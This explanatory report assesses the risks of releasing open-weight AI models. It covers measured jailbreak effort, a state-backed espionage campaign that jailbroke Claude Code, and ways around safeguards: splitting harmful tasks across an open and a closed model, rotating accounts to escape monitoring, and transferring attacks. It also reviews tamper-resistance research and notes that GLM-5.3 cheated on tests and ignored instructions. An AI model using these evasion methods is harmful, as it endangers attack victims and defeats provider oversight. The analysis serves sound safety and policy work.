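Anthropic designed the scale for its own hosted models, but it can also be applied to published weights. Once someone has uploaded a copy of a model with its safeguards removed, that copy is easy to find, works for many kinds of attack and takes no jailbreaking skill to use. Its grade would then depend almost entirely on how much the model adds to existing tools. The draft also lets reviewers raise the grade if a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, and jailbreaks of published weights almost never can be.

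### How long expert attackers need

Closed systems are also vulnerable to jailbreaks. The UK's AISI, which tests models from most of the leading laboratories, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though some models now take its experts longer to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team at AISI broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for the later one. AISI calls this a 40-fold increase in effort. The figure applies to biological misuse, which companies have worked especially hard to prevent.

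Other safeguards are much weaker. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were only slightly harder to break. In a public contest AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Davies attributes most of the progress to the money and effort companies spent on safeguards, including separate classifiers.

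Attackers have improved too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier test took seven hours, but the two figures do not establish a trend because the tests involved different models and different kinds of harm.

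Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If that ratio applied to a closed model that takes six hours to compromise, an open-weight equivalent would take 24 minutes.

Hours are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges, and they probably understate the advantage of having the weights. AISI works with the companies whose models it attacks, so its experts presumably do not have to replace banned accounts. It also reports what it finds, so the company can fix the weakness and the next attacker has to spend the hours again. Once someone has removed the safeguards from a copy of the weights, nobody using that copy has to repeat the attack.

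### Misuse that a provider noticed too late

Closed models have also helped real attackers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group jailbroke Claude, used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

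Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims as it identified them. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. The chance that any one request would lead to a ban must have been tiny, so the 20% in the invented example may be far too high for a patient attacker who can make each request look ordinary.

Seeing the attack still let Anthropic warn the victims, give evidence to the authorities and build better classifiers. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own machines, investigators would have had to rely on whatever traces it left on the victims' networks. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy could transform much of the criminal hacking economy, because gangs could supervise teams of AI agents without a provider watching.

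Hosted fine-tuning can narrow the gap further by letting a customer weaken a model's refusals without having the weights. However, the provider still sees the training data, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service.

### Splitting a task between two models

The espionage group had broken its work into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own. An attacker with an open-weight model can take this further by sending only the harmless-looking parts of a task to a strong closed model and giving the rest to the open-weight model, which does not refuse.

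Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps. They defined uplift as

$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

where the first rate is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes correctly by attacking the strong model, and the second is the share that the weak model completes on its own. Most existing test questions were useless for this purpose because weak models could already answer them. The team therefore had a model write 4,800 new questions. They kept those that several strong models answered in the same way, that Claude models refused, and that two weaker open-weight models usually got wrong. Fifty multiple-choice questions on biology survived.

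The attacker could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. The weak model, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, did about as well as guessing. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Most effective jailbreak | Task split between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
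| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

On GPT-5, the model that refused most reliably, splitting the task worked much better than jailbreaking. It answered about 48% of the partial questions but about 1% of the complete ones. On the Claude models and Gemini, an ordinary jailbreak worked at least as well as splitting. Splitting may therefore become more attractive to attackers as providers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

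The benchmark probably overstates how much a strong model would help with a typical harmful task, because the team chose questions that weak models got wrong. Agreement between models is also an imperfect test of whether an answer is right, and choosing among listed answers is much easier than completing a biological project. The results are better evidence that refusals can miss a harmful task split into parts than that attackers could carry out such a task.

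These experiments show that a new open-weight model can help people misuse closed models, even if it is much weaker than they are. But the experiments needed only a model with 7 billion weights, which anyone could already download, so releasing another small model would add very little. Releasing a strong one might add more. By AISI's measure, the leading open-weight models are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so an attacker could do most of the work privately and send a provider only the few parts that the open model couldn't manage. The provider would then have fewer requests in which to spot a pattern.

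Brown and colleagues found that divided tasks are harder to detect than jailbreaks when a defence checks one request at a time. They had more promising results from defences that track each customer's requests and look for signs of misuse across them. These defences rely on customers keeping the same account, so an attacker who rotates accounts may escape them. They also cover only the closed model, so nobody monitors the part of the work that runs on the attacker's own machine.

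### Attacks that carry over to closed models

Releasing weights can also affect other companies' models, because an attack developed on one model may transfer to another. A 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that attacks developed on open-weight models could work on the closed models of the time. Those models relied mainly on refusal training, whereas the best-guarded closed models today also have classifiers.

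Transfer is valuable to an attacker because it moves the failures to a private machine. Suppose that rehearsing on an open-weight model raises the chance of success per API try from 5% to 30%, and that the chance of a ban after a failure is still 20%. The chance of succeeding before a ban rises from 21% to

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.20} \approx 68\%$$

without any change to the closed model or its monitoring.

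It is unclear whether rehearsal still helps this much. During the suspension of Fable 5, the programmer Simon Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever solved the problem that the 2023 paper raised, and thought the company's newer classifiers might be relevant. Zingg and colleagues reviewed the research in October 2026 and concluded that access to weights can make attacks more successful, and that published training data and methods can also help attackers. Their conclusion is mainly about attacks on the published model itself rather than the transfer of attacks to a closed one.

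The GLM-5.3 test is a little evidence against easy transfer, since the one technique Anthropic could try on both models worked on GLM-5.3 and failed on Claude. But the researchers were testing a few simple techniques, not searching for one that would transfer. Nobody seems to have recently published a measurement of how often attacks developed on the strongest open-weight models get past a closed model with its classifiers running.

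Some expert attackers may not need an open-weight model for practice. The Star reports that AISI's team used an algorithm to send an unnamed AI system thousands of automated requests until it gave dangerous instructions. An ordinary customer who did this would be conspicuous, so developing an attack on an open-weight model and then using it on an API probably matters most to attackers who want to keep their accounts.

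Even where attacks transfer from open models to closed ones, attackers can already develop them on many open-weight models. A new release makes closed models less safe only if attacks developed on it transfer better than those developed on existing open models. This is most likely when a company publishes a model built with much the same data and methods as the closed model it sells. The company could check for this before release by testing whether attacks on one model work on the other.

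### Equal budgets, equal tasks and the cost of detection

None of these studies fully measures what an attacker gains from having the weights. Anthropic compared different models, AISI counted experts' time but not the risk of losing an account, and Brown and colleagues gave each attack the same number of calls but used short questions. An experiment to measure this would use one open-weight model and give several teams the same money, time and harmful tasks. Some teams would have the weights, while others could reach the model only through an API with strong safeguards. Because the model would be the same, any difference in results would come from the type of access.

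Other teams would attack the best closed model through its API, with or without a stripped open-weight model to help them. The results would show whether a weaker model without safeguards is more useful to an attacker than a stronger one behind filters, and how much an attacker can do with both. Judges would score the tasks each team completed instead of whether the model complied. In cybersecurity, the teams could attack computers set up for the test, as Anthropic's researchers did.

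The provider would have to agree to the experiment but leave its usual monitoring on, and its monitoring staff should not know which accounts belonged to the teams. A banned team would have to get a new account, and the money and time this took would count against its budget. The organisers would also record whether the provider noticed each team before or after it had finished, because a ban after a successful attack does little to protect the victim. The organisers should be able to find enough attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months on a test of an earlier Claude model.

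A month later, new teams would repeat the tasks using everything the first teams had learned. The provider would have had time to repair its safeguards, and the teams with the weights would start from copies whose safeguards had already been removed. If the API teams still did nearly as well for the same money, the hosted safeguards would give the developer little reason to keep the weights private. If the API teams' costs had risen sharply while the other teams' costs had fallen close to zero, the hosted safeguards would be providing protection that a public release would remove.

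## How much dangerous capability appears when safeguards are removed

Losing a model's safeguards matters only if the model is dangerous without them. Stripping a model that can't help anyone make a weapon or break into a network changes little, even if the attack works every time. If *q* is the chance that someone strips a published model, the release exposes on average

$$q \times (C_{\text{stripped}} - C_{\text{intact}})$$

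where *C* is the model's score on a test of dangerous capability and the difference in brackets is the safety gap.

White-box jailbreaks are mainly evidence about *q*, the probability that safeguards are removed, which is already close to 1 for open-weight models. If a new jailbreak raises *q* from 0.95 to 1, it exposes another 0.2 points of dangerous capability on average in a model with a safety gap of 4 points, and another 3 points in a model with a gap of 60. The size of the gap therefore matters far more than the new jailbreak.

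A small gap between a model's dangerous-capability scores with and without safeguards isn't always reassuring, because the model may have refused very little to begin with. A developer therefore needs to know the score without safeguards as well as the gap.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the first prominent attempt to measure the dangerous capability that appears without safeguards before releasing a model's weights. In an August 2025 study of the company's gpt-oss models, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could afford to retrain it. They assumed the attacker had technical experts, specialised training data and more than a million dollars to spend on computing.

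The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. They then tried to make copies of the model as capable as possible. For biology, they rewarded correct answers to specialist questions, let the model search the web, and gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, its weakest area. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

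The comparison models were OpenAI's closed o3 and, in biology, three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results for the copy trained for biology.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
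| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Faults in procedures that experts had never put online | Worse | Clearly better |

The retrained model beat human experts at the long written answers but not at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after the extra practice. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

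Most of the improvement in biology came from the model complying with requests and searching the web. OpenAI had roughly halved some biological material in gpt-oss's original training data, but this had no obvious effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

The released gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there was no safety gap to measure. Special training raised its score on the professional puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 reached the goal without hints. The retrained model mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes such as wasting time, misusing its tools or giving up on a promising approach.

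Retrying would have helped an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional puzzles given 367 tries at each. A well-funded attacker could make that many tries on a private machine when searching published code for flaws, but that many against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models and nothing significant in cybersecurity. Under its safety policy, a model poses "High" biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, and the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, so the results supported release. This argument depended on OpenAI's own judgement of o3, and the company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

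Newer models have overtaken the ones in that comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. A developer that compared a new model with o3 or DeepSeek R1-0528 today would learn little about what releasing it would add. The study's method is still useful, but its finding that no model could complete a simulated attack without help applies to the models of 2025.

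### The Inkling test

Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its two Inkling models in 2026. It trained copies to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that these copies "did not provide new uplift" and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI also tested Inkling for dangerous capabilities before its release.

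The company's account of its release decision gives no scores and names neither the tests nor the models it used for comparison. Readers can't tell whether "comparable" means a difference of one point or ten, or whether the testers had also removed the other models' safeguards. "Uplift" here refers to results on test tasks, since the account describes no trial comparing people who had Inkling with people who didn't.

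The test may also have been milder than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes training the copies to comply but not to get better at dangerous tasks. It is still reasonable to believe the safety gap was small, because the company says Inkling was not among the most capable models. The company expects the balance of risks to change as its models approach the frontier.

### Larger models have more to expose

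FAR.AI measured how the safety gap changes with size in five Llama 3 models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes how the team removed refusals by fine-tuning and by interfering with the models' internal activity, then tested their knowledge of hazardous chemistry. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

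where accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly and compliance measures how readily it goes along with dangerous requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 70%. With safeguards on, both comply with 10% of dangerous requests. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives effective capabilities of 4% and 7%. After someone removes the safeguards, both comply with 90%, and their effective capabilities rise to 36% and 63%. That is an increase of 32 points for the small model and 56 for the large one, although the attack raised compliance equally in both.

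FAR.AI found that larger Llama models were more accurate, and that compliance rose sharply once it removed the safeguards. The gap in dangerous capability between the models with and without safeguards therefore widened as the models grew. A developer should test the model it plans to release instead of relying on results from smaller models in the same family.

The measure is fairly crude, so the trend is more reliable than any single score. A model that knows no chemistry would get about 25% of the answers right by guessing among four options, so if it complied with 90% of requests, its effective capability would be about 23%. The team also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions but compliance on open-ended versions of the more dangerous ones, so the product of the two is not the share of dangerous requests that the model answers correctly.

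### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, recent open-weight models refuse so little that evaluators can measure most of their ability without removing their safeguards. The UK's AISI estimates how far these models trail closed ones by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. It also tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines in a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

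| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI estimates from these results that leading open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. CAISI, in a separate assessment, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6. On the company network, however, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier. The estimate therefore describes the best open model better than open models in general.

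Open models were also cheaper. AISI compared each open model with a closed one on tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so real costs may differ. An attacker who waits a few months therefore gets similar ability at a lower price.

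The lag seen so far may change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and the institute warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them.

AISI and CAISI tested the next strong open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights became public in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it scored 32% on a test of writing code to exploit known software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the strongest American models, with their system-level safeguards off, averaged 28.5.

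Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models managed it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often Kimi K3 would succeed, but its one success shows that an open-weight model can sometimes finish such an attack. Less than a year earlier, gpt-oss had failed in simpler simulated networks unless it had hints.

### What evaluators found in GLM-5.3

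Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after training it to find software flaws by practising cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to the company's own figures, reported by Axios, the model found 84.5% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. A model that has practised similar tasks may do better on this benchmark than in other kinds of attack, so the result doesn't mean that open models had caught up with closed ones.

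Independent evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open models. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's September finding that it was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

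Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with the company's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and concluded that both models could build complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, without human help. This shared ability doesn't mean the models are equally skilled, so the finding is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required many dependent steps. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular used the official release and that the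 model refused none of the tasks, so getting these results did not require removing its safeguards.

GLM-5.3 therefore has a small safety gap on such tests, but its dangerous capability is high, which measuring the gap alone would miss. Better jailbreaks could add little to what attackers can already do with the model in cybersecurity.

### From test scores to real attacks

None of these scores measures uplift, because no test compared people who had the model with people who did not. The simulated company network also had a deliberately built route to the goal, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it initial access.

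Memorised code can also inflate scores. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Having memorised the original version helps a model find a planted flaw, but helps much less with a flaw that was always there. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

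Epoch AI's attack on Firefox is stronger evidence because it used real software. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a recently fixed flaw to tamper with the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections blocked it from reading files. The model worked out why it had failed and combined several further steps until the attack succeeded. Getting past such obstacles is closer to real hacking than solving an isolated puzzle is.

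Even this test did not measure uplift, because the researchers first had to build a realistic test environment and did not ask a similar team to try the same attack without GLM-5.3. Such attacks used to require either considerable time and expertise or access to restricted models, so the uplift was probably substantial for some attackers. But a spy agency that already employs experts might gain only speed, and a beginner might fail to set up the environment.

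Single-task tests can also understate the danger. Saxe points out that no single task limits most of the criminal hacking economy. A gang might profit more from a model that is fairly good at twenty routine jobs than from one that occasionally solves a very hard problem.

### Why biology needs separate evidence

AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other dangers. A model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, get immediate feedback and try again. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and work out what went wrong, often after waiting days for a result. The novices who did better with AI on computer-based biology questions did not have to do any of these things.

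Biological capabilities are also harder to test than hacking, because researchers can safely let a model attack a browser on their own computers but cannot let anyone make a dangerous pathogen to test the model's advice. They use harmless substitutes, such as finding errors in ordinary laboratory procedures, and then have to judge how far the results apply to making a weapon. The gpt-oss study depended on this kind of judgement.

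Evidence about the current open models is also less direct. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. This shows that the model was more willing to answer, but not how useful its answers were. Thinking Machines reported no new uplift from Inkling but gave no scores. So a government should not infer from GLM-5.3's hacking that an open model can already help a novice make a weapon, or be reassured by a 2025 study of gpt-oss.

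### How developers can underestimate a stripped model

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason not to try too hard to make it dangerous. OpenAI made a serious effort. It used its best training methods and tried several others, which added no more than four percentage points on the cyber tests. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their tools were simple and that they did not try restoring the biological material OpenAI had removed. AISI likewise says its testing probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to each one.

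A developer may also have only a few weeks to test a model before release, while attackers can spend years improving their tools and training data. The same weights could therefore become more dangerous over time. A developer should treat its measured score as a minimum and leave a margin between that score and any level it considers unacceptable.

The cost of running a large model can limit who is able to use its dangerous capabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes GLM-5.2 as having 750 billion weights. Even if they took up as little space as those of the larger gpt-oss model, they would fill about 400 gigabytes, more than five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold.

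Renting access is much cheaper than buying hardware. AISI estimated that one of its longest runs on the simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2. But an attacker who uses a commercial host leaves records and might be blocked by filters. The cost of hardware therefore mainly limits attackers who want privacy and a very capable model but have little money. It is unlikely to stop a state or a successful criminal group, and it offers less protection each time a smaller model reaches the same ability.

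### Tests that would settle the question

An independent body could measure the dangerous capabilities of models without safeguards better than their developers can. It would remove the safeguards from the new model and the best existing open models, using the same methods and budget for each, and then train every copy for the dangerous tasks. It would choose the comparison models and decide what level of capability is unacceptable before seeing any results. It would publish the scores, unless the details were dangerous, and repeat the tests as attackers' tools improved.

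The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by two governments already had some of these features. The governments named the tests and turned off the American models' system-level safeguards. They did not train Kimi K3 to be more dangerous, cover biology, or have people try to use the model.

Uplift trials would fill that last gap. Organisers could randomly assign people to work with the internet alone, the internet and the best existing stripped model, or the internet and the new stripped model. In cybersecurity trials, participants would attack a practice network that human defenders were watching. In biology trials, they would do harmless laboratory work that required some of the same skills as making a weapon. The difference in results between the two groups with models would measure how much uplift the release adds. Comparing the existing-model group with the internet-only group would show how much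 uplift people could already get.

Suppose 10% of the internet group succeed, compared with 30% of the group with a model. A trial with about 100 people in each group would usually detect that difference. But if 18% succeed with the existing model and 19% with the new one, a trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Uplift trials can therefore reveal a large increase in danger but cannot confirm that a release adds almost none. A developer making that claim would still have to rely on test scores. A small trial that found no difference would be weak grounds for publishing a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe.

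## Whether safeguards can survive the release of the weights

A developer that cannot show its model to be harmless without safeguards might instead try to make the safeguards hard to remove. It can train a finished model to suppress a dangerous capability, or it can keep the model from learning the capability at all.

Refusal training suppresses a capability but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Unlearning aims to erase hazardous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that it has tended to obscure that knowledge instead. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading unlearning methods. Those examples could not have taught a model hazardous knowledge such as virology, so it must still have been in the weights.

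If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker must find it elsewhere and either train the model on it or supply it with each request. That is harder than removing refusals, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make suppression last with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They first applied an unlearning method to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Then, in each of 750 rounds, they simulated short fine-tuning attacks, measured how far the attacks had undone the unlearning, and adjusted the pre-attack weights so that the same attacks would undo less of it.

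In words, TAR looks for weights that still withhold the dangerous capability after an attack and have not lost ordinary ability:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss, averaged over many attacks, is high when attacks work. The second is high when the model becomes worse at ordinary tasks. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

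For the first loss, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word than by making the attacker's training error as large as possible. When they maximized the error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights, and the attacker soon recovered.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The scores after attack are averages over as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks.

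| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Under the same attacks, the biology score climbed back to 61.3% with the best earlier method. TAR was a large improvement by this measure, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a loss few developers would accept in a model they hoped people would use. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

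### Making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that is meant to make a model lose its general ability if anyone fine-tunes it on harmful material.

It relies on gradients. A gradient shows how a model's error changes as the weights change, so training uses it to decide which way to move them. SEAM computes one gradient for harmful examples, *g*ₐ, and another for ordinary ones, *g*_b, and trains the model until the two point in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on ordinary tasks changes by roughly

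$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, (g_a \cdot g_b)$$

When the gradients oppose each other, the product in brackets is negative and the ordinary error rises. A short attack might not raise it enough, so SEAM also pushes the model further from giving harmful answers, which forces the attacker to take more steps. A third part of the training keeps the model refusing harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the model's average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%, and people could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks. Weak attacks left the model's abilities largely intact but failed to make it comply with harmful requests. The strongest attack brought its average score below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

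But an attacker who ruins one copy still has the original download and loses only the computing used in the attempt. SEAM therefore has to work against every attack that someone has the resources to try. Wang and colleagues left very large models for later work, along with attacks designed to teach a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities. TAR and SEAM were also among the fine-tuning defences that failed against attacks requiring fewer resources when Kuo and colleagues tested them in May 2026.

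### How tests have overstated durability

Some defences were weaker than their first tests suggested, even against fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into random noise. They tested the versions released by the defences' developers and mostly used attacks that the developers said their defences could resist.

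Repeating an attack often defeated the defence. Fine-tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from TAR's original evaluation five times each. In the original results, two had recovered no hazardous biology knowledge and the third had raised the score to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five new runs scored above 60%. Using standard fine-tuning software made the attacks even more reliable.

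Scores also depended on how testers asked the questions. An early version of TAR scored about 25% when testers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. It scored above 45%, without any attack, when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole answers. A later version no longer had this weakness but was too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Averages can hide a failure too. If 24 of 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and the other two raise it to 65%, the average is only 28%, but an attacker can use one of those two and get 65%.

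Qi and colleagues also found that, when TAR worked, much of its protection seemed to come from fine-tuning going wrong in the first few steps. Attacks that got past those steps usually recovered most of the model's knowledge of biological weapons. TAR and RepNoise had both suppressed capabilities that were still in the model. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biological weapons largely restored the knowledge TAR had suppressed, and 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of a RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

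The two cases seem to be typical. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples. They add that when other researchers run the tests, the best methods last only several hundred steps. The TamperBench team likewise found no defence that both resisted its attacks and preserved the model's abilities. Such defences may still stop a customer from accidentally weakening a model's refusals, and Qi and colleagues think this would be useful progress if developers claimed no more.

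### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

The most durable results so far come from leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full text and some on a filtered version. Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further attention. In the strictest version, the team removed all the remaining documents. In a milder version, a small AI classifier decided which of these to keep for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

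The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times what the best competing defences could resist. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly defeated a defence added after training, but it did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. By the standard that TAR and RepNoise failed, the filtered models lacked that knowledge.

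White-box jailbreaks that attacked internal activity raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on a harder version of the test that hid the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks had made the models better at guessing. This is plausible, because someone who always picked the longest answer on the standard biology test would score 46%. The team had already removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

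Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this until someone fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the missing information.

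How much this matters depends on what a model adds to a document that its user already has. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may add little, because a person who can find the document can also read it. But a novice may not understand the document, or know which one to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that knows no virology might also be poor at searching the virology literature. In March 2026 they knew of no test of this in large models. The lack of such a test is probably the most important gap in the case for filtering, because current models can search the web and work through long documents without help.

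### What it costs to teach the missing material

Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it cost roughly $200. O'Brien and colleagues also consider computing power a weak barrier, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

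They expect good training material to be harder to get. The documents they used in their attacks came from a research project that cost more than $200,000, and even those are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. An expert who already had it would face a much lower barrier than a novice, and could then share the retrained model with novices.

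Any barrier made of computing costs also shrinks over time. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer that wants it to stay above *B* dollars for *t* years needs a safeguard that today costs at least

$$C = B \times r^{t}$$

to remove. The forum post uses two rates, 1.4 for cheaper hardware alone and 4.2 if training methods also keep improving. To keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to remove today at the slower rate and about $740,000 at the faster one. The author therefore sees such safeguards mainly as a way to buy time for other defences.

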